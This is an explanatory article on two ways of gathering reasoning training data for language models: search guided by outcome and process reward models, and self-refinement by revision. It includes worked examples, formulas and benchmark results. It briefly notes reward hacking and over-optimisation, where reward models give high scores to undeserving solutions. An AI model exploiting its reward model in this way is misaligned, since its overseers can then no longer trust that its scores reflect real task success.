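# Search guided by reward models and self-refinement by revision: two ways to collect reasoning data for training language models

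## Reasoning trajectories and the two ways to produce them

A reasoning trajectory is a written solution to a problem, consisting of a series of reasoning steps and a final answer. A step is usually one deduction or intermediate result, though Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* that some methods count the whole response, or a single token (a word or piece of a word), as a step. Language models get more problems right when they write the steps out. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on school word problems, which means they trained an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer.

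Training a model to reason this way takes many trajectories, and paying people to write them is prohibitively expensive, according to Ke and colleagues. Models can instead write several per problem for the cost of the computation. But many of a model's solutions are wrong, so the main difficulty is getting solutions that are better than its typical first attempt. One way is to search by sampling many whole or partial solutions, scoring them and keeping the best. The other is to revise one solution by criticising and rewriting it.

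### The self-training loop

Search and revision both produce data for self-training, in which a language model, called the policy model, writes solutions and later learns from them.

1. Generate: the policy model writes one or more trajectories for each problem in a training set.
2. Select: some test decides which trajectories to keep.
3. Fine-tune: the policy model trains on the kept trajectories.
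4. Repeat: the fine-tuned model writes the next batch.

The third step minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big]$$

Here x is a problem, y a kept trajectory from the training set D, y_t its t-th token, and p_θ the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to that token. The loss falls as each token of the solution becomes more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. The formula does not distinguish a lucky guess from a careful derivation, so the quality of the reasoning the model learns depends on which trajectories the first two steps keep.

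Early versions of the loop had no trained judge. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and put a few worked examples in its prompt. GPT-J wrote one solution to each problem, and the researchers kept it if the final answer matched the known one, a test called an answer check. Where GPT-J failed, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for a solution leading to it, which they called rationalization. They then deleted the hint so that the training example looked like unaided work. They added hints because failures otherwise yield no training examples, and the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J.

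On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, STaR reached 10.7% accuracy, compared with 5.8% for a GPT-J fine-tuned on answers without working. Rationalization made little difference there (10.1% without it). It helped more on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models and called their method ReST-EM. They sampled 32 solutions for each training problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and used at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. They left out rationalization because in early trials it produced many more false-positive trajectories, in which the final answer is correct but the reasoning is faulty. Three rounds brought PaLM 2-L, the largest model they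 tested, to 41.9% on MATH. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped a little more than just adding data. On programming problems the second round made results worse, and the researchers suspect the model overfit to a small set of problems.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-L on about 5,000 MATH problems, once with one human solution per problem and once with one model-written solution per problem. Training on the model-written solutions gave higher accuracy, and the researchers guess that this is because such solutions are closer to the text the model already tends to produce. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that an outside expert's solutions can fit a model so poorly that training on them degrades abilities it already had.

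In a newer comparison, a small open model also learned more from its own solutions than from a stronger model's. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, which raised its average over eight mathematics and programming benchmarks only from 49.8% to 50.0%. Fine-tuning it instead on its own correct solutions to the same questions raised the average to 54.3%. In the PaLM 2 experiments, however, the smaller PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

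*CHIMERA* (2026) still uses the plain loop. It generates trajectories with a large open model, checks their answers, and uses the correct ones for fine-tuning. The unsolved problems go to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and needs no stored solution.

### Three sources of judgement

Checking a solution's final answer takes little compute and is hard to game, but it doesn't test the reasoning that led there. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to enlarge their training set, GPT-J reached more correct answers through wrong reasoning, and training on those solutions made it worse. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) cite the same weakness as their reason for guiding the search in *ReST-MCTS* with a trained reward model.

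A reward model is trained to score solutions or parts of solutions. Once trained, it can score them without a known answer. There are two main designs.

- An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether final answers were right. Given a new solution, it estimates the probability that the solution is correct.
- A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step or each partial solution. It can therefore mark down a solution at the point where the reasoning fails, whatever the final answer turns out to be.

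Both are learned, so they make mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) lists bias, poor calibration and reward hacking (high scores for work that does not deserve them) among the weaknesses of PRMs.

The remaining source of judgement is a written critique from a language model. A score can only be used to rank solutions, but in a critique the model can also point out which line is wrong and why, which helps in rewriting the solution. A critique can be wrong, however, even when it sounds confident. Some methods also use a model's written verdict to select solutions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes one such method, Self-Verified Distillation, in which a model answers questions without known answers and is then prompted to verify its own solutions, and the results are used to filter them.

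### One problem, two routes

Cobbe and colleagues give a problem that shows the difference well. A kennel has 3 German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and 2 bulldogs, which each eat 3 kilograms. How many kilograms of food do the dogs need in a week?

Suppose the search route collects four attempts. A and B are errors that fine-tuned GPT-3 models made on this problem, C is the correct solution, and D is an invented false positive.

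| Attempt | Working | Answer | Answer check | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 × 7 = 35; 3 × 7 = 21; 35 + 21 = 56 | 56 | fails | counts one dog of each breed |
| B | 5 × 7 = 35; 2 × 7 = 14; 35 + 14 = 49 | 49 | fails | counts one Shepherd, and takes the number of bulldogs for their appetite |
| C | 3 × 5 = 15; 2 × 3 = 6; 15 + 6 = 21; 21 × 7 = 147 | 147 | passes | sound |
| D | 3 × 7 = 21; 21 × 7 = 147 | 147 | passes | multiplies by the days twice and leaves out the bulldogs |

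The answer check removes A and B but does not distinguish C from D. An ORM might favour C, but it was trained on labels that marked solutions like D as correct. A good PRM would give D a low score at its first step, so search would keep C. If the search works on partial solutions, it can drop A after the first line and use the saved computation on a more promising candidate.

Revision might start from attempt A. A model writes a critique of it, noting that the first line covers only one Shepherd when the kennel has three and that the second line makes the same mistake with the bulldogs. The model then rewrites the solution with 15 and 6 kilograms a day and arrives at 147. The critic can be a stronger model or the policy model itself, in which case the loop is called self-refinement.

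If every attempt ignores the number of dogs, search has no good solution to keep, however accurate the scoring. Revision can repair such an attempt, but only if the critique finds the error; otherwise the wrong answer, 56, remains. A mistaken objection to the correct answer, 147, may also lead to a wrong revision.

### What each route leaves in the training set

The simplest thing to store is a clean solution, which here is attempt C alone. Both search and revision can supply one. Discarding the first attempt and the critique from a revision leaves only the rewrite, which has the same form as a solution found by search.

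Another option is to store a pair, with C as the preferred solution and A as the rejected one. Search produces such pairs from high-scoring and low-scoring attempts, and revision produces them from the rewrite and the original. The usual training method for pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It makes the preferred solution more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against a frozen copy of the model. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the largest effect, and a constant controls how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy. DPO was developed in work on human preferences, but an answer check or a reward model can also choose the preferred solution. Unlike the fine-tuning loss above, DPO also uses what was wrong with A.

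Revision can also keep the whole sequence of attempt A, a remark that it is wrong, and then C. The aim is to train a model to notice and repair its own errors as it writes. Search can produce similar sequences. Ke and colleagues describe work that uses bridging sentences to join failed branches of a search tree to the successful path. These sequences raise the question of whether the model should also learn to write the error.

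*Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cuts failed trajectories off partway, samples new continuations and keeps those that reach the right answer. The loss covers only the continuation, so the model is given the failed beginning as context but isn't trained to produce it. He and colleagues use a loss with one term for the rewrite and another for the full sequence, including the first attempt. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 57.6% after training on their 6,000 sequences, compared with 54.3% after training on its correct solutions alone. However, its answers became very long and full of self-revision, and they needed a second training stage to shorten them. *LogicTrack* (2026) combines clean solutions, single corrections and multiple corrections in one training set.

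### Answering a question and collecting data

Search and revision can be used to answer questions at test time or to collect training data. At test time, they use extra computation on a question to return one answer. In data collection, they use that computation on training problems, and the model fine-tuned on the results may later answer in a single attempt. Cobbe and colleagues used extra computation only at test time, sampling 100 solutions per problem and returning the one their ORM scored highest. They did not fine-tune the generator on the selected solutions. STaR used extra computation only for data collection. Ke and colleagues note that one search tree can serve both purposes, since its best path is an answer and its good and bad branches are training data.

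A method that works well at test time may not produce good training data, and vice versa, mainly because of the answer check. Training problems usually come with known answers, so a rewrite that ruins a correct solution can be discarded, and only some computation is wasted. At test time there is no known answer to check against, so the same rewrite makes the final answer wrong. A reviser that does as much harm as good at test time could therefore still be a useful source of training data. A search that picks good answers at test time may be a poor source, because it may mostly return solutions the policy model could already write, and training on these improves the model little. The computation is also spent only once for a training set, but again for every question at test time.

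### Benchmarks and accuracy measures

Most of the experiments use three sources of problems. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems, 5,000 of them for testing, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Its answers follow strict formatting rules, so a program can check a model's answer against the known one. The third source is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose problems Hendrycks and colleagues place at level 5. Researchers use each year's 30 problems as a small, hard test.

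The models that researchers start from have improved a great deal. In 2021, the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tried scored 6.9% on MATH. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 91.0% on MATH and 45.8% on AIME 2025 before He and colleagues trained it. A six-point gain on MATH in 2023 is therefore not directly comparable to a six-point gain on AIME now, and comparisons between methods are only reliable when both start from the same model.

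Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled solution is correct. It is noisy on AIME, so Chen and colleagues averaged 32 samples per problem. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on AIME 2025 after training on recovery sequences and 34.7% after training on the same number of clean solutions, but this difference amounts to less than one problem in thirty.

Pass@N is the probability that at least one of N sampled solutions is correct. The standard estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), draws n samples, where n is at least N, and counts the c correct ones:

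$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - \binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

The fraction is the chance that N solutions picked from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct solutions out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. Pass@N doesn't measure whether anyone could tell which solution is correct. A random pick from the five would be right 20% of the time and a perfect judge would be right about 78% of the time, so a scoring method could improve on random choice by at most about 58 percentage points.

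## Training the reward models that guide search

A reward model chooses among sampled solutions better than chance only if its scores distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. That depends heavily on its labels, the judgments of correctness given for the example solutions it learns from. Checking final answers provides labels for whole solutions with almost no effort. Labels for single steps are harder to get, and researchers have taken them from people, rollouts (completions sampled from a partial solution), other language models and proof checkers.

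### Answer checks for outcome reward models

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K for two passes through the training set and sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem. They labeled each solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise, then trained a second model, the ORM, to predict these labels. They stopped fine-tuning the first model after two passes because longer training made its solutions less varied, and training the ORM requires varied examples.

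The usual loss for one solution, with label y and predicted probability r, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead, and report that the choice made a negligible difference. Their ORM predicts after every token, with the same target throughout a solution. It learned more slowly than an ORM that predicted only at the end, but overtook that ORM, which soon overfitted. With the ORM choosing among 100 of its solutions, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering once. The ORM gave no benefit when there were few training problems. A small ORM with a large generator did much better than a large ORM with a small generator, so the researchers suspected that the ORM often relies on coarse cues and does not check the work thoroughly.

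Answer-check labels can give false positives, such as attempt D in the kennel problem. In addition, a label of 0 doesn't show where the solution went wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more 0 adds little information.

### Human step labels

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had people label each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 MATH problems. The labellers saw the known final answer but did not see a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem.

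For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This saved labour and simplified the comparison with an ORM, because the step labels then gave the same information as an outcome label and added only the position of the first error in a wrong solution.

To avoid paying for labels on obvious mistakes, the researchers picked solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM, and retrained the PRM between batches. In experiments with smaller models, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The selection also skewed the dataset toward wrong final answers. Only 14% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, though 73% of the steps are correct.

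The PRM predicts a label after the last token of each step, so one pass over a solution gives all the step scores. To rank solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities. Using the lowest step probability instead did almost as well (77.6% against 78.2%). The product slightly favours short solutions. Five steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.77 and ten give 0.60, while the minimum is 0.95 either way.

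The PRM reached its 78.2% accuracy on 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. Those problems, now known as MATH500, have become a standard test set. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for self-consistency, which takes the most common final answer.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed, came second, and answer checks came last. The difference between the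 two kinds of outcome label roughly indicates how much false positives reduce an ORM's performance.

### Rollout labels

Human labels are expensive, and PRM800K covers only one model's way of writing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with sampling. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model complete it N times, and checked the final answers. If a_j is the answer of rollout j and a* the known answer, the label for the step is one of these:

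$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, and the hard label records whether any of them does. Suppose a five-step solution ends in a wrong answer and each step gets eight rollouts:

| Cut after step | Rollouts with the right answer | Soft label | Hard label |
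| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The model could still solve the problem from step 3 but never from step 4, so the method places the error at step 4.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems this way, with eight rollouts per step, and trained their PRM on the hard labels. When the PRM chose among 256 solutions by DeepSeek-67B, accuracy on MATH500 was 47.0%, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for self-consistency. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K when choosing among solutions from Llama models. The researchers attributed this to their dataset being four times as large, and to a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K and the Llama solutions being scored.

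*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which avoids sampling eight rollouts at every step by using binary search to look for the first error. It takes a wrong solution and samples rollouts from the midpoint. If any succeeds, the error must lie in the second half; if none does, it probably lies in the first. It then splits that half the same way. With eight rollouts at each split, a 16-step solution takes 32 rollouts instead of 128. OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and reuses them as new solutions to search. It prioritizes wrong rollouts that started from a point where most others succeeded, because these contain mistakes the model should have avoided.

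This produced 1.5 million step labels without human labour. Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4% when the PRM's scores were used as weights in a vote over final answers. Some of that gain may come from the voting, which often helps even without a reward model.

### What a rollout label measures

A rollout label estimates the chance that one particular policy will reach the right answer from a given point. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call this the value of a step and distinguish it from the step's correctness. A step can be logically correct without making success any more likely.

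A step's hard label matches its correctness under strict assumptions. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines correctness by two axioms: if every step is correct, the final answer is right, and if any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong. A step is then correct exactly when at least one correct solution contains it, which is what a hard label tests for. But real models break the second axiom whenever they recover from an error or guess correctly.

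Attempt A in the kennel problem begins with 5 × 7 = 35. A strong policy could take this as one Shepherd's food for a week, multiply it by three and still reach the correct answer, 147, so the step would get a high label. A weak policy would continue to the wrong answer, 56, and the same step would get a 0.

Guessing has a similar effect. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, however bad the step was. Hard problems can cause the opposite error. If the policy succeeds from a sound step only 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time, and the step gets a hard label of 0.

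More rollouts can make hard labels less accurate, because with enough attempts some rollout succeeds from almost any step. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter model were right 86% of the time with four rollouts, but less often with more. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew, though PRMs trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well. Binary search is especially vulnerable to lucky rollouts. If the error is at step 4 of 8 and one rollout from step 4 recovers, OmegaPRM treats the first four steps as correct and looks for the error among steps 5 to 8.

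The labels depend on a policy, so they also go out of date as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning with their PRM, and used the PRM to choose among the model's solutions on MATH500 before and after that training. Selection with the PRM scored 37.3% before training, compared with 35.1% for self-consistency, but 41.1% afterwards, compared with 42.3%. The researchers concluded that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. Repeated rounds of self-training could cause the same problem.

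*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, addressed the noise. According to Liu and colleagues, the team combined rollouts with a language model prompted to judge the steps and relied on their consensus. A lucky rollout then isn't enough to pass a step the judge rejects. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), Park, Greenewald and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version of the resulting Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the best small open model on PRMBench, a test of PRMs, and that Math-Shepherd's purely automatic labels led to lower precision in detecting errors. The two PRMs also started from different base models, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

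Other researchers avoid rollouts. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds chains of symbolic deductions, some with deliberate errors, and labels each step by whether it follows from what came before. These labels are accurate, but the planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into the language of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and labels the step by whether Lean accepts it. A faulty translation can make the label wrong. In one example, the step relies on the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation names the theorem in a form that the Lean library does not accept, so a sound step gets the label "incorrect".

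*LeanPRM* also shows that researchers disagree on what counts as a wrong step. Its labels mark the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a common test of whether a model can find the first error, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. The paper attributes most of its model's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference, but does not test that explanation directly.

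### Calibration

Some uses of a PRM require an estimate of the chance of success, so its scores should match how often the policy succeeds. Park and colleagues compared PRM scores for partial solutions with the success rates of rollouts from the same points. The scores were usually too high, particularly for weak policies and hard problems. A PRM's input contains only the problem and the steps so far, so its scores cannot account for which model will continue the solution.

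The Brier score measures a reward model's error as the mean squared difference between the predicted and observed success rates. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 0.10 on MATH500 solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 0.41 on AIME 2024 and 2025 solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The second score is worse than always predicting 50%, which would score at most 0.25.

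To correct this, Park and colleagues collected rollouts on 500 MATH training problems and retrained only the PRM's output layer, so that it gives several quantiles of the success rate instead of one number. With p the observed rate and r the prediction for quantile β, the loss is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\,p-r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\,r-p)$$

At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the model learns a cautious estimate that the true rate should exceed about nine times out of ten. In the two cases above, the Brier score of the median prediction fell to 0.08 and 0.07.

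Calibration makes little difference when a PRM only ranks solutions to the same problem, since adding the same optimism to every score leaves the order unchanged. It does matter for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each has probability p of being right, the number needed to get at least one right solution with probability C is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For C = 0.99, that means 7 samples at p = 0.5 and 90 at p = 0.05. When Park and colleagues used the uncalibrated PRM to set the number of samples, Llama-3.2-1B got about one per MATH500 problem and scored 22.8%. With the calibrated PRM, it used 64% of a 64-sample budget and scored 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it reached with all 64. But a better output layer can't add information that the PRM lacks. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that PRM scores correlate less with eventual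 success the further a partial solution is from its end, which is a problem for any search that prunes early.

### Linking the steps to the outcome

An ordinary PRM learns each step's label as a separate classification task. Nothing in the loss ties the scores of successive steps to one another or to the final answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, add that tie with conditional reward modelling. Their model predicts h(t), the probability that step t goes wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the whole solution of T steps is right is then

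$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

and the reward for a step is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards of all the steps add up to log S(T). Lightman and colleagues had also multiplied step probabilities, but only to rank finished solutions. Here the product is part of the training loss. For a correct solution, training raises S(T). For a wrong one, it lowers S(T) and raises the probability that the first error occurred at the labelled step.

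Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained this conditional model and several other reward models on the Math-Shepherd data with the same base model. When choosing among 32 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH500, the conditional model reached 56.6% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary PRM and 51.8% for an ORM. With only eight solutions, the ordinary PRM was ahead, by 54.2% to 53.0%. These differences are small compared with the models' distance from 84.6%, the share of problems for which at least one of the 32 solutions was right. The conditional model's clearer advantage is that its scores are comparable across problems. When the researchers pooled solutions to different problems, it ranked correct ones nearer the top than the other models did. This is useful for selecting training data with a single threshold.

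In this model a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong, yet current reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for this with two probabilities per step. The break probability α is the chance that the step turns valid reasoning invalid, and the repair probability β is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If g is the probability that the reasoning is currently valid, then

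$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose the reasoning is certainly valid (g = 1) until a step with α = 0.9, which lowers g to 0.1. If the next step has α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, g rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815. If β were fixed at zero, g would fall to 0.095, and the formula would reduce to the product used in conditional reward modelling.

PRM800K contains few labels after a first error, so it offers little evidence about repairs. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of it and added three times as many solutions labelled only by outcome. An outcome label applies to the last value of g, which depends on every earlier α and β, so training adjusts those too. On ProcessBench the model scored 58.3% with step labels alone, 56.2% with outcome labels alone and 65.8% with both. For picking the best of several solutions, it scored 74.2% with outcome labels alone and 74.4% with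 both, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had many more step labels, scored 74.1%. Removing repair lowered the score by 0.8 points in that setting and by 3.3 points in beam search, where the PRM has to score unfinished reasoning.

### Long chains of thought

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 first write a long stretch of exploratory thinking, with false starts and changes of mind, and then a short, orderly response. Most PRMs learned only from orderly solutions. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such PRMs can still pick good training data from outputs that include the exploratory thinking. They had each PRM select the 1,000 outputs it scored highest from 59,000 written by a Gemini model, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection. The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy in per cent; GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

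| Source of the 1,000 examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Human selection | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in those columns mean little. The Math-Shepherd PRM was no better than random choice on any of the four tests, although it had scored short solutions well. The larger Qwen model came close to the human selection. It did slightly better on three of the tests when it scored only the orderly response and not the thinking, which supports the view that the format was part of the problem.

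Zou and colleagues then trained ReasonFlux-PRM on 10,000 outputs that include the thinking. The target score for a thinking step combines its similarity in meaning to the matching step of the final response, a rating of its logic by a strong model such as GPT-4o, and its coherence with the step before. A further reward covers the overall strategy. Fine-tuning on data selected by the 7-billion-parameter version brought an average gain of 12.1%, and they report that its selections were better than those of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the human curators. A possible weakness is that two of the three step scores measure whether a step stays on topic, which a wrong step can also do. The weighting also favours whichever score is highest, so it can partly hide a poor rating for logic.

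### Reward models that write out their judgement

The PRMs described so far turn a step directly into a number. A generative PRM first writes an analysis of the step and then gives its verdict. Liu and colleagues describe several from 2025. ThinkPRM starts from a model that already reasons at length and is trained on verification texts that another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote for PRM800K problems. GenPRM also writes and runs program code to check a step, so calculations don't depend on the model's arithmetic. StepWiser learns to judge steps through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on how much a step changes the success rate of rollouts. It therefore has the same weaknesses as rollout labels, even though it gives reasons for its verdicts.

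Search still needs a numerical score to rank solutions. One way to get this score is to ask the model, after it has written its analysis, whether the solution is correct, and use the probability it assigns to "Yes".

In the direct comparisons that Liu and colleagues surveyed, generative reward models usually chose better solutions than models that output only a score, given the same base model. They also found that models that reason better in mathematics and programming tend to be better judges. That suggests a policy model would judge least reliably on the problems it most needs help with. The other drawback is that generative reward models need more computation. An ordinary PRM scores a whole solution in one pass, while a generative one that writes a separate analysis for each step would have to write 1,000 analyses to score 100 ten-step solutions. The same computation could be used to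 sample more solutions instead.

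## Best-of-N sampling as a source of training data

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest search that uses a reward model. It has three steps for each problem:

1. The policy model writes N full solutions independently, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ.
2. The reward model scores each solution.
3. The solution with the highest score wins.

The highest-scoring solution then serves as the answer at test time or as a training example in data collection. When training problems have known answers, researchers often drop the reward model and keep the solutions whose answers match, a method they call rejection sampling. Both methods judge solutions only once they are complete, so they use as much compute on solutions that start badly as on those that start well, and beam search avoids some of that waste.

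### Turning scores into a choice

Ranking solutions with a PRM requires combining its step scores into one score per solution. The usual ways of doing so can pick different winners, as these invented scores show:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.33 | **0.97** |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.41 | 0.80 |
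| 3 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.70 | **0.62** | 0.90 |

The minimum rates a solution by its weakest step. The product treats the scores as independent probabilities that each step is right, so solution 2 loses a little for each of its four mildly doubtful steps. Taking the last score makes most sense for a PRM trained on rollouts. Nothing remains to be sampled after the last step, so its label is just the answer check. The last score therefore works like an ORM and has the same weakness. Solution 1 wins even though its third step is probably wrong according to the PRM.

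Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} r_i$$

Suppose one solution to the kennel problem ends in 56 and scores 0.9, while three end in 147 and score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Best-of-N returns 56, but the vote adds up the scores for each answer and returns 147, by 1.3 to 0.9. The vote selects an answer but doesn't determine which solution to train on, and in data collection it is mainly useful as a substitute for a known answer.

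### How many samples, and how clean the data

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a problem is right. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

$$P(\text{at least one right}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With p = 0.2 and N = 16 this is about 0.97. At p = 0.05 the same 16 samples give only 0.56.

A right solution among the samples is of no use unless the reward model picks it. Suppose the reward model accepts right solutions at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Of all samples, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are right is then

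$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the results are:

| Chance p that one attempt is right | At least one right in 16 | Accepted solutions that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | nearly 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The same reward model therefore gives fairly clean data on easy problems and mostly wrong solutions on hard ones. Selection multiplies the odds that a solution is right by t/f, where t and f are the fractions of right and wrong solutions that the model accepts. Here t/f is 4.5, and at p = 0.05 the odds start at 1 to 19. For 90% of the accepted solutions to be right, with t still at 0.9, f would have to be about 0.005. In practice f may be higher on hard problems, since Park and colleagues found process reward models (PRMs) most overconfident there. If f rises to 0.4, only about 11% of accepted solutions are right at p = 0.05.

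When the reward model only accepts or rejects solutions, drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is accepted, but a randomly chosen accepted solution is no more likely to be correct. With finer scores, the selected solution's score tends to rise with N, so the result depends on which solutions score highest. If a few wrong solutions do, a large enough N will lead to one of them being selected, which is over-optimisation. Checking the final answer avoids most of this problem.

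### How far selection moves the model

Selection changes which solutions are likely, and there is a limit on how much. Rank all the policy model's solutions to a problem by score, and let u be the share that score no higher than a given one. Best-of-N makes that solution N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. With N = 16, the very best solutions become 16 times as likely and the median one about 2,000 times less likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the overall shift as the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. Since ln u averages −1/N among the winners, the divergence comes to

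$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

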